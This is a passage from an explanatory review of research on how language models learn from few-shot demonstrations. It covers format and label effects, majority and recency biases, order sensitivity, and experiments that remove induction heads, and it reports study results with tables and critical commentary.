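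They then compared each model's replies with and without demonstrations. The label-space gain is the number of correct answers among replies that moved from the first group to the valid one, minus the correct answers lost in the other direction, divided by the number of questions. The format gain is the same calculation for the second group. Discrimination covers replies that were valid both times:

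$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that became right} - \text{right answers that became wrong}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

For example, suppose that of 100 replies, demonstrations turn 12 from "neutral" into valid ones, 9 of them correct, which is a gain of 9 points for label space. They also fix the wording of 4 correct answers, a gain of 4 points for format. Among the replies that were already valid, 8 change from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, a net gain of 1 point for discrimination.

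Long and colleagues tested four models from 2023 with five random demonstrations each, on nine classification datasets (seven for Llama 2). The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label space | 8.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Format | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Discrimination | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 0.1 |
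| Reported total gain | 19.3 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 17.0 |

In ChatGPT, label space accounts for 59% of the measured benefit, format for 35% and discrimination for 6%. In Llama 2, the shares are 79%, 20% and 1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting models to give a recognisable answer.

The exact shares are less reliable than this general result. By definition, the three parts should add up to the total gain, but ChatGPT's add up to only 14.9 points. Mistral's average label-space gain depends heavily on one dataset, TREC, and falls from 8.7 points to 2.6 when TREC is left out. The task in TREC is to classify questions by the kind of answer they need, and only 9.4% of Mistral's replies were valid without demonstrations.

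Demonstrations can also change many answers while the discrimination score stays small, because the improvements and losses nearly cancel out. Among ChatGPT's replies that were valid both times, about 13% changed from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong.

The calculation also counts some knowledge of the task as part of the label-space effect. In the made-up example, guessing between two labels would get about 6 of the 12 new answers right, but the model got 9. Reinforcement could explain why the model stopped writing "neutral", but the extra correct answers require some ability to judge sentiment. The method can't show whether that ability came from training alone or whether the demonstrations improved it.

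### Wrong labels and plain instructions

Reinforcement also predicts that wrong labels should do little damage to format-following, because a demonstration that labels a bad review "positive" still pairs "Answer:" with a permitted label. Long and colleagues found this when they replaced every correct label in the demonstrations with a wrong one. The share of replies that became valid fell from 18.7% to 18.3% in ChatGPT and from 13.8% to 11.2% in Mistral.

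This helps explain the earlier result of Min and colleagues, who used 26 datasets and usually 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with only wrong labels kept 97% of the benefit for GPT-J (2021) in multiple choice. Random labels did more harm in some cases, such as a dataset of financial sentences on which GPT-J lost nearly 14 points.

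However, avoiding free text can't fully explain Min and colleagues' results. They compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a model could never predict a remark such as "Oh, an interesting question", yet demonstrations usually still helped. When random English words replaced the labels, models that predicted labels in the usual way lost 5 to 16 points. Seeing the real labels must therefore also affect how a model chooses between them.

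The inputs also mattered, since replacing them with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. This is compatible with the MMLU result, where masking the questions left the probability of the four letters unchanged, because Min and colleagues measured correct answers. Demonstrations without their subject matter can still teach a model to answer with a letter, but they are less useful for finding the right one.

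When the demonstrations lacked either inputs or labels, models performed about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. But MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large (2019) with extra training on learning from demonstrations, kept 95% of its gain in classification when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels. Pairing inputs with labels evidently helps even when both are random, at least for a model trained on such pairs.

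Instructions can also make a model follow a format, which is the biggest problem for reinforcement as a general explanation. Long and colleagues gave the models a list of permitted labels instead of demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.5% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| List of labels | 73.6% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 63.2% |
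| Demonstrations | 72.9% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Both | 73.4% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.8% |

In three of the four models, a list did about as well as five demonstrations, even though it has no worked examples pairing "Answer:" with a label. Repetition is therefore not necessary for following a format. But unlike LLaMA-65B, all four models had extra training in following instructions. Reinforcement could still be the main way that models without this training follow a format, and one of two ways that models with it do.

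Long and colleagues also found that demonstrations resembling the query can improve discrimination. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a related ability, using prompts in which a sentence about steak should get the label given earlier to omelettes and pancakes.

### Which tokens does the query rely on?

If formatting tokens matter so much, a model should do badly when the query can't use them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested this with attention knockout. The model read four demonstrations normally, but the query could not attend to one type of token in them: formatting tokens, content words, or stopwords such as "the" and commas. The query could always attend to the labels. The table gives average accuracy on six classification datasets for three models from 2023.

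| Hidden from the query | LLaMA-33B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 73.6% | 80.2% |
| Content words | 80.1% | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| Stopwords and line breaks | 77.3% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| Formatting tokens and line breaks | 48.9% | 40.1% | 57.3% |
| Formatting tokens, but not line breaks | 72.4% | 71.2% | 76.4% |

Hiding the formatting tokens and line breaks lowered accuracy by 23 to 34 points, while hiding the content words barely changed it, even though there were about four times as many content words as formatting tokens. This suggests that most of the information the model needs to answer the query comes from the parts of the demonstrations that recur.

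The drop is smaller in the bottom row. With the line breaks visible, hiding "Answer:" and the other formatting tokens lowered accuracy by only 2 to 9 points. (The table's caption describes the line breaks as hidden, but the text describes them as visible, and the higher accuracies fit the text.) In the test that produced the larger drop, OpenLlama 3B (2023) had identical accuracy on all six datasets whether only the formatting tokens were hidden or the stopwords were hidden as well. Unless the stopwords contributed nothing, the test may have hidden more than Bai and colleagues intended.

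The importance of line breaks recalls the "Let's think step by step" test, but successive reinforcement can't explain it here. In these prompts, a line break follows each input and each label, but "Answer:" always stands between the line break and the next label, so the link between them could only be distant. The model more likely uses line breaks to store information about the text before them.

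Bai and colleagues also compared deleting the content words from the prompt with keeping them but hiding them from the query. LLaMA-33B's accuracy was 70.4% when the words were deleted and 80.1% when they were hidden. In the three smaller models they compared, accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower with the words deleted. Content must therefore reach the query indirectly, through the formatting tokens, stopwords or labels that come after it. The vector at an earlier "Answer:" contains more than the fact that this word has appeared again.

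An explanation based only on token repetition treats "Answer:" as the same token in every demonstration, but the model may use it to hold a different summary each time. Repetition could still help the query find those summaries.

To isolate the effect of repetition, Bai and colleagues replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with meaningless strings of letters. In one version, the same strings appeared in every demonstration and in the query. In another, the strings changed each time.

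| Formatting tokens | OpenLlama 3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| The same random strings | 52.6% | 15.5% | 49.3% | 68.2% |
| Different random strings | 38.8% | 11.6% | 24.3% | 64.2% |

Repeating the strings raised every model's average score, by 25 points for LLaMA-13B but only 4 for LLaMA-33B. Meaning mattered as well, since replacing ordinary words with repeated nonsense lowered the largest model's score by 13 points. LLaMA-7B did so badly with any random string that its result provides little evidence about repetition.

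The gap between the last two rows may understate how much repetition helps, because the colons and line breaks stayed the same. It may also overstate the effect, because changing the strings makes the format inconsistent, as in the MMLU test. Bai and colleagues report that repetition also helped when the formatting tokens were ordinary words, but that comparison has the same problem. They tried to eliminate repetition by using a single demonstration, where random strings lowered LLaMA-33B's accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0%, but those strings still repeated once, in the query.

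The newest model in their tests was Gemma 3 4B (2025). On three datasets, its average accuracy was 81.4% with the formatting tokens hidden and 85.6% with the content words hidden. They give no score for the full prompt, but the formatting tokens seem to matter far less here than in the main results for older models. The difference may come from how the test treated line breaks rather than from newer models depending less on format. On the same datasets, the older Mistral 7B averaged 82.6% when its formatting tokens were hidden but its line breaks were visible.

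## How do order and label balance sway the answer?

Suppose a prompt contains three positive reviews, then a negative one, then a new review to label. "Positive" is the most frequent label and "Negative" is the most recent, while "Answer:" comes directly before each label. The model's choice could depend on how often each label appears, how recently it appeared, or which tokens are next to it. Token co-occurrence reinforcement concerns the last of these, but the three usually vary together, so it is easy to attribute a bias to the wrong one.

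### Majority and recency in GPT-3

The effects of order and label balance were known before the repetition account. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 (2020) four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others. When one label was more common in the demonstrations, the model predicted it far too often, which they called majority-label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time, although half the test reviews were positive.

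Both biases also appeared when the model had to state facts. After four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, when only 24.7% should have. It overused the answer from the last demonstration by 16.1 percentage points and the one from the first by 8.5.

Zhao and colleagues found that such biases mostly shift the model's probabilities toward one label without reducing its ability to tell the labels apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many negative reviews positive, but raising the probability required for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time. To estimate the shift, they asked the model to label the text "N/A", which has no sentiment. In one case it gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" corrects for the shift. If a review gets 60% for "Positive"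 and 40% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer becomes "Negative".

Majority-label bias persists in models newer than GPT-3. *BiasICL* (2025) reports it in models that read medical images, whose positive predictions rose almost in proportion to the share of positive demonstrations. The bias seems weaker in better models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes smaller effects in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones on a sentiment test with four demonstrations.

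### When every answer is D

Yan and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced a majority-label bias in LLaMA-65B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and spread the correct answers in the test set evenly over the four letters. In the demonstrations, they made D the correct answer by swapping the contents of option D with those of the correct option, so every demonstration was still valid. The table gives accuracy for different numbers of demonstrations.

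| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D questions, balanced demonstrations | 52.3% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| D questions, all demonstrations answered D | 52.3% | 58.7% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Other questions, balanced demonstrations | 63.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Other questions, all demonstrations answered D | 63.4% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 61.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

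When all five demonstrations had the answer D, the model's accuracy rose almost 18 points on questions whose answer was D and fell about 6 points on the others. There were three times as many of the others, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Across the 1,140 questions, the model got about 50 more D questions right and about 54 more of the others wrong, which moved overall accuracy from 63.2% to 62.8%. As in GPT-3, the demonstrations mainly made the model choose one answer more often.

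The bias grew with the share of Ds. With five demonstrations, accuracy on D questions was 61.6% when Yan and colleagues changed half the answers to D, and 66.9% when they changed three quarters. Changing all of them added another 10 points, perhaps because D was then the only letter that followed "Answer:".

A single demonstration with the answer D gave no advantage over a single ordinary one. This is unexpected under the repetition account, since one previous copy of a sentence was enough to raise the probability of most of its tokens in the earlier experiments. GPT-3 had also often repeated the label of a single demonstration. The bias in LLaMA-65B, whatever its cause, needs at least two demonstrations to show up in accuracy.

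### Label frequencies or links between tokens?

A simpler explanation is that the model learns that D is a common answer in this quiz. Suppose it starts by treating each letter as if it had already appeared once, then counts. After $n$ demonstrations, of which $n_D$ have the answer D, it expects D with probability

$$P(D) = \frac{n_D + 1}{n + 4}.$$

If every answer is D, this expectation rises from 25% with no demonstrations to 40% with one, 50% with two and 67% with five. The rise slows as demonstrations are added, much like the rise in measured accuracy after the first one. This expectation doesn't depend on any link between "Answer:" and D. In these prompts, D appears as an answer exactly as often as "Answer: D" does, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

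In balanced prompts, where a quarter of the demonstrations have the answer D, the pair "Answer: D" appears 0.25 times on average with one demonstration and 1.25 times with five. Yet accuracy on D questions stayed at about 60%, so it seems to depend on the share of answers that are D rather than the number. Reinforcement can also explain this, because the links to A, B and C grow at the same rate and compete with the link to D. But with this competition, the reinforcement account makes the same prediction as the view that the model learns how frequent each answer is.

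Coin flips test frequency learning more cleanly because there is no question to answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several models, including Llama-3.1-8B (2024), prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails". All the models initially favoured heads. Models without instruction training largely ignored a sentence stating that the coin was biased, but all the models moved toward the true frequency when the prompt listed actual flips. Three flips helped a lot, but even 100 weren't enough to match the true frequency completely.

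In a further test, the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and then 25% of the time for another 50. Ordinary counting adapts slowly to such a change. The models adapted faster, and Gupta and colleagues could describe them well by letting old flips fade. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the running counts of heads and tails, and let $h$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After each flip,

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + h, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1-h),$$

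and the model expects heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary counting. When it is smaller, recent flips count for more.

The same rule can produce both of GPT-3's biases. Suppose both counts start at 1, with "positive" in place of heads. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, ordinary counting gives "Positive" 67%. Fading with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives it 47%, so the last label slightly outweighs the majority. The fading would have to be faster to approach GPT-3's strong preference for "Negative".

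An attention head can do this kind of counting. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied LLaMA-7B (2023) and GPT-J (2021) on sentences labelled "foo" and "bar". They found a few heads that collect information from the label positions and raise the label that receives more attention. When they removed one of the two "foo" demonstrations, total attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. They attribute recency bias to position information, which increases attention to later labels. Leaving out attention to anything but labels, the share that goes to label $y$ is

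$$A_y = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} e^{s_i + r_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i + r_i}},$$

where $s_i$ measures how well demonstration $i$ matches the query and $r_i$ is the bonus for being recent.

This expression contains all three influences. A frequent label has more terms in the top sum, a recent one has a larger $r_i$, and $s_i$ depends on the text that came with the label. If every demonstration matches the query equally well and the weight doubles from each demonstration to the next, the four reviews have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so "Negative" gets 8/15 of the attention, or 53%. Apart from the starting counts, this is the fading rule with $\gamma = 0.5$. An induction head that matches on "Answer:" would also divide its attention among the labels that followed it.

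Frequency learning and successive reinforcement are therefore hard to treat as competing explanations here, because successive reinforcement suggests how the model arrives at the predictions that frequency learning describes. The connection to attention is still uncertain, since Gupta and colleagues found that the amount of attention had a negligible effect on how closely the models followed Bayesian updating.

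The two accounts could differ on how models depart from the true frequencies. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models (2024) with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Small models stayed too close to 50%. Larger ones often overshot, moving toward 0 or 100% when the flips supported only about 25 or 75%. A learner of frequencies shouldn't overshoot, but a reinforcement loop that pushes "Answer is A" almost to certainty might. However, all seven models were instruction-tuned, and the prompt asked them to predict the next flip. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, "heads" is always the best single guess, so the larger models may have overshot because they were answering the question as asked.

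### A polite phrase before D

A direct test for a link has to change the text near D without changing how often D appears. Yan and colleagues did this by adding a phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice." just before "Answer:" in every demonstration with the answer D. They also added the same phrase to every test question. If distant reinforcement had linked the phrase to D, the model should have chosen D more often.

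It did, but the effect was small. The last row of the table shows the share of prompts in which at least one demonstration would pair the phrase with D, assuming a quarter of demonstrations have the answer D.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on D questions, no phrase | 59.7% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy on D questions, with phrase | 63.6% | 64.1% | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.6% |
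| Gain in percentage points | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Prompts that pair the phrase with D | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 76% |

The phrase doesn't favour D by itself. Without demonstrations, adding it lowered accuracy on D questions by 2.8 points, so something in the demonstrations must have reversed its effect. But the gain shrank as the chance of seeing the phrase with D tripled, and was no longer statistically significant with five demonstrations.

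The gain may not keep growing partly because the pair is rarely repeated. Five demonstrations contain only 1.25 Ds on average, so most prompts show the phrase with D once or not at all. "Answer:" appears right next to a letter in every demonstration, and these stronger adjacent links may increasingly outweigh the phrase's link to D. But this doesn't explain why the gain is already 4 points with one demonstration, when three quarters of the prompts would contain no pairing. To produce that average, the link would have to add about 16 points in the remaining quarter.

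The model may instead be responding to a contrast. If the only demonstration has the answer B and no phrase, a question with the phrase differs from it, which could make the model less likely to answer B. It would help to test prompts with the phrase in the question but in none of the demonstrations, and to give every prompt the same number of phrase-and-D pairs. Yan and colleagues report neither control. The phrase results are their best evidence for distinguishing a link between tokens from an effect of frequency, but they support the link only weakly.

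### What would repetition predict about order?

When whole demonstrations are shuffled, "Answer:" still comes before the same labels, and every input still comes before its own answer. If reinforcement depends only on how often tokens appear together, the order should make little difference, especially since distance had little effect on separated tokens in the random-string experiments. The account doesn't by itself explain why the last demonstration would count most.

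Yan and colleagues suggest that a good order works by avoiding accidental links. Reordering can change only the links that cross from one demonstration to another, such as the link from each label to the next. After the labels positive, negative, positive, negative, these links should favor positive, because the earlier negative label was followed by a positive one, whereas recency bias favors negative. When the two positive labels come first and the two negative ones last, both favor negative.

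The evidence doesn't favour either rule in general. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. One order scored 88.7% in the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% in the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders in the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

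They also ranked the six possible sequences of labels, ignoring which review had which label. These rankings too differed between models with no clear pattern. If all the models shared one rule, such as favouring the last label, the same sequences should have tended to do badly in every model. Six sequences from one set of reviews is a small sample, but the result makes a universal recency rule unlikely. Bias toward one label is still part of the problem, because most of the bad orders made the model predict one label far too often. Correcting for this bias with the "N/A" method raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders.

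Yu and Ananiadou tested one mechanism for the order effect by removing position information from the label heads they had identified. This reduced the variation in accuracy across four orders by 23.4% in LLaMA-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. They attribute the remaining variation to layers before the label heads, where position also affects how the model combines information from the demonstrations. This could help explain why the best order is hard to predict from the labels alone.

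Newer models are less erratic, but order still matters. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano (2025), using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the demonstrations changed. In GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations. The best order for one collection of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. Pair counts inside the demonstrations can't predict any of the variation caused by order, because they are the same in every order.

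### Before or after the question

Moving all the demonstrations together changes their position but not their order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, placing the same block of five demonstrations at four points in the prompt. Two points were in the system prompt, which holds general instructions, and two were in the user's message, one before the question and one after it.

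On MMLU, average accuracy was 34% without demonstrations. It rose to about 69% when the demonstrations were at any of the three positions before the question, but only to 45% when they came after it. Placing them at the start of the prompt worked best on average across tasks, but on MMLU the differences among the first three positions were below 3 points and not statistically significant. The best position also depended on the model and the task. Llama 3 70B, for instance, usually did best with the demonstrations at the start of the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou therefore recommend testing the placement instead of relying on a default.

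The sharp drop in accuracy when the demonstrations follow the question is hard to attribute to weaker repetition, since they still come before the answer and contain the same pairs. One likely cause is that a transformer reads from left to right, so it can use the demonstrations while processing the question only if they come first. When they come last, five other questions also separate the original question from the answer. The model may then give an answer in the right format but to the wrong question. Accuracy alone can't show how many errors are of this kind.

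### Learning from the length of an input

Some accidental patterns involve no particular token. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose demonstrations so that one label always had long inputs and the other had short ones. They used seven two-label tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B (2024) and OPT 6.7B (2022).

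The models learned to associate input length with label, and accuracy for each label was lower on test inputs whose length didn't match that label's demonstrations. The bias generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and usually grew with more. In one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce it. Model size had no consistent effect among OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

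Length is a property of the whole input, so a count of recurring tokens can't represent it directly. The count could still track length indirectly, because long inputs contain more commas and more words like "and", which would then appear more often with one label. Choosing the longest and shortest inputs may also select for other differences, such as sentence complexity. If neither explains the result, the model must be linking the label to a summary of the input, which it could do by storing information about each input at the tokens that follow it.

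The bias can also be useful. After Schoch and Ji trained Llama 3 8B on examples with a length bias, demonstrations with the opposite pattern could counteract the length bias without further training.

### What comes after a repeated word

These experiments change the order of whole demonstrations or the position of a block. Order also matters within a text. After seeing "is red", a model with induction heads should expect "red" after "is", but not "is" after "red". *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested this preference for forward order using a method from research on human memory. People who have just recalled a word from a list tend to recall one of its neighbours next, most often the word that followed it.

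The researchers used the ordinary and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B (all 2024) and Mistral 7B (2023). Each model read 500 common English words in random order, then the word from the middle of the list a second time. The researchers recorded the probability that each word on the list would come next. They repeated this with 5,000 random orders to average out links in meaning, such as the one between "sky" and "blue".

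Five of the eight model versions gave their highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word earlier. Human recall also favours words a few places away in either direction, but these models mainly favoured that one word. The base version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word, while Llama showed almost no preference. The table gives the probability of the word that had come next. For the instruction-trained models, the first column shows the result with one random head removed.

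| Model | Intact, or nearly | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.4% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |

The absolute probabilities are low. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the favoured word gets less than 0.2%, which is what each of the 500 words would get if all the probability were spread evenly over them. This is not very surprising, since each pair had appeared only once, among hundreds of other words. The stronger reinforcement in the random-string experiments came after several repetitions.

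Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered the preference in all five versions that had it. Removing random heads usually raised it, perhaps because some of those heads promote other words. The exception was the basic Gemma model, which had the strongest preference and lost most of it with either set of heads removed. The ranking also may not separate the heads sharply, because Bajaj and colleagues report that most heads in these models have similar induction scores.

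They then tested serial recall, which means repeating a list in its original order. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 different letters. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to copy the tenth. Llama and Qwen learned to do this from the prompt, but Mistral and Gemma did not do so reliably. The main measure was how often the model followed a recalled letter with the letter that came next in the original list.

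The instruction-trained Llama scored 0.98 on ordered recall with all heads in place. Removing 50 induction heads lowered its score to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. The instruction-trained Qwen scored 0.00 without the 50 induction heads and 1.00 without the 50 random ones. This contrast disappears when 100 heads are removed. Llama then scored 0.12 without the induction heads and 0.21 without the random ones, and Qwen scored 0.25 and 0.00. The basic Llama model did slightly worse without 25 random heads (0.46) than without 25 induction heads (0.54). Induction heads matter for ordered recall, but the best evidence comes from removing a moderate number of them.

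A model that chose each letter's most frequent successor would usually fail at this task. Each list contains 14 of 25 letters, so a typical letter has already had a successor about nine times in the first nine lists and their copies, and the successor usually changes from list to list. The correct successor has followed it only once in the tenth list, while each earlier successor has followed it at least twice.

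To succeed, the model must either favour the latest list or match several letters at once, which works because two lists rarely share a run of three letters. An induction head that matches on more than the current token could do the latter. Token co-occurrence reinforcement, as Yan and colleagues define it, would need an added rule specifying which earlier occurrence counts most.

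## What happens to few-shot accuracy when copying heads are removed?

Recalling a list in order is a copying task, so removing induction heads should damage it. In most few-shot tasks, the model must also find what the demonstrations have in common and apply it to a new input. If reinforcement between tokens explains how models do this, removing induction heads should lower few-shot accuracy much more than removing other heads. Researchers have tested this in many models, and their results conflict.

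### The original case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in large language models. They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period.

By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this measure the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy. If $L_t$ is the model's average loss on the $t$-th token of a text, then

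$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

While induction heads were forming, the difference between the model's loss on the 50th token and its loss on the 500th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the probability it gives the correct 50th token.

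Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the models. A one-layer model normally can't form induction heads, because the circuit needs heads in two layers. They let each position's key, the vector that a head checks when deciding where to attend, mix in the key of the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma) k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. The strongest evidence came from removing heads, which showed that induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in small models without multilayer perceptrons. But no heads were removed from the largest models, and the paper describes the evidence there as correlational.

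They preferred the token-loss difference to few-shot accuracy because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks, though they acknowledged it can't isolate particular abilities. The loss difference stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was about the same in models of very different sizes. But few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models Yin and Steinhardt tested kept rising throughout training, so the two measures can't be tracking quite the same ability.

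The token-loss difference on the opening of the first Harry Potter book shows that, once induction heads had formed, the models were better at finishing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Co-occurrence reinforcement predicts both results, and this reinforcement helps on average because names recur in ordinary text.

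### Removing heads from Llama 3 and InternLM2

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova directly measured few-shot accuracy in two models released in 2024, Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3% by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, so differences between layers could not explain the result.

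In their tasks, which Doan and colleagues later adapted, strings such as "P L P L" were labelled "Foo" and random strings were labelled "Bar". In the word version, a fruit paired with an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture paired with a profession was "Bar". The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| | All heads | Without 1% induction | Without 1% random | Without 3% induction | Without 3% random |
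|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten induction heads lowered accuracy on the letter task by 31.6 points, about six times the drop from removing random heads. The drop was smaller in InternLM2-20B but still much larger than with random heads. On word pairs, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by only 3 points with ten demonstrations, but by 11 points with five. With more demonstrations, the remaining heads can evidently maintain most of the accuracy.

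These losses can't come from models failing to follow the answer format, because Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. A model could not lose points by replying with something else, so the heads must have helped it choose between "Foo" and "Bar".

But literal copying can't distinguish between the two labels. Suppose the query is "J E J E:" and no demonstration contains a J or an E. The colon is the only query token that has appeared before a label, so a head that matched on it alone would promote both labels. To be useful, the head has to give more weight to the labels of strings with the same pattern as the query, which requires some summary of each string.

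Olsson and colleagues had already found a head that both copies tokens and matches patterns in a model with 13 billion parameters. The prompt contained lines such as "March snake: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from each colon went to earlier lines of the right type. The head also copied random tokens, so it counted as an induction head. The results from Llama-3-8B therefore support the idea that heads that can copy are important, but they don't show that recurring tokens alone determine the answer.

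Doan and colleagues removed the top 3% of induction heads from LLaMA-3.1-8B, which lowered the share of pattern examples the model labelled correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points. When they also removed the late-layer repetition neurons, the drop exceeded 90 points in three of the five tasks. Removing random heads and random neurons together had almost no effect.

These losses look less extreme when both classes are included. On the repeated-letter task, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 76.7 points for strings with the pattern and raised it by 14.5 points for strings without it. The classes were the same size, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. It fell by only about 19 points on another letter task. Unlike Crosbie and Shutova, Doan and colleagues treated whatever token the model produced next as its answer, so some errors may be replies that were neither "Foo" nor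 "Bar".

### Blocking only the copying pattern

Removing a head removes everything it does, not only copying. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran a second experiment with attention knockout, in which they kept the induction heads but stopped each token from attending to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In the letter tasks, the kinds were labels, line breaks and colons. For example, the final colon could no longer attend to the "Foo" or "Bar" after an earlier colon.

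Blocking the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B from attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence lowered accuracy on repeated letters by 26 points, from 91.3% to 65.3%. Removing these heads entirely lowered it by 31.6 points, so most of their contribution to this task depends on this attention pattern.

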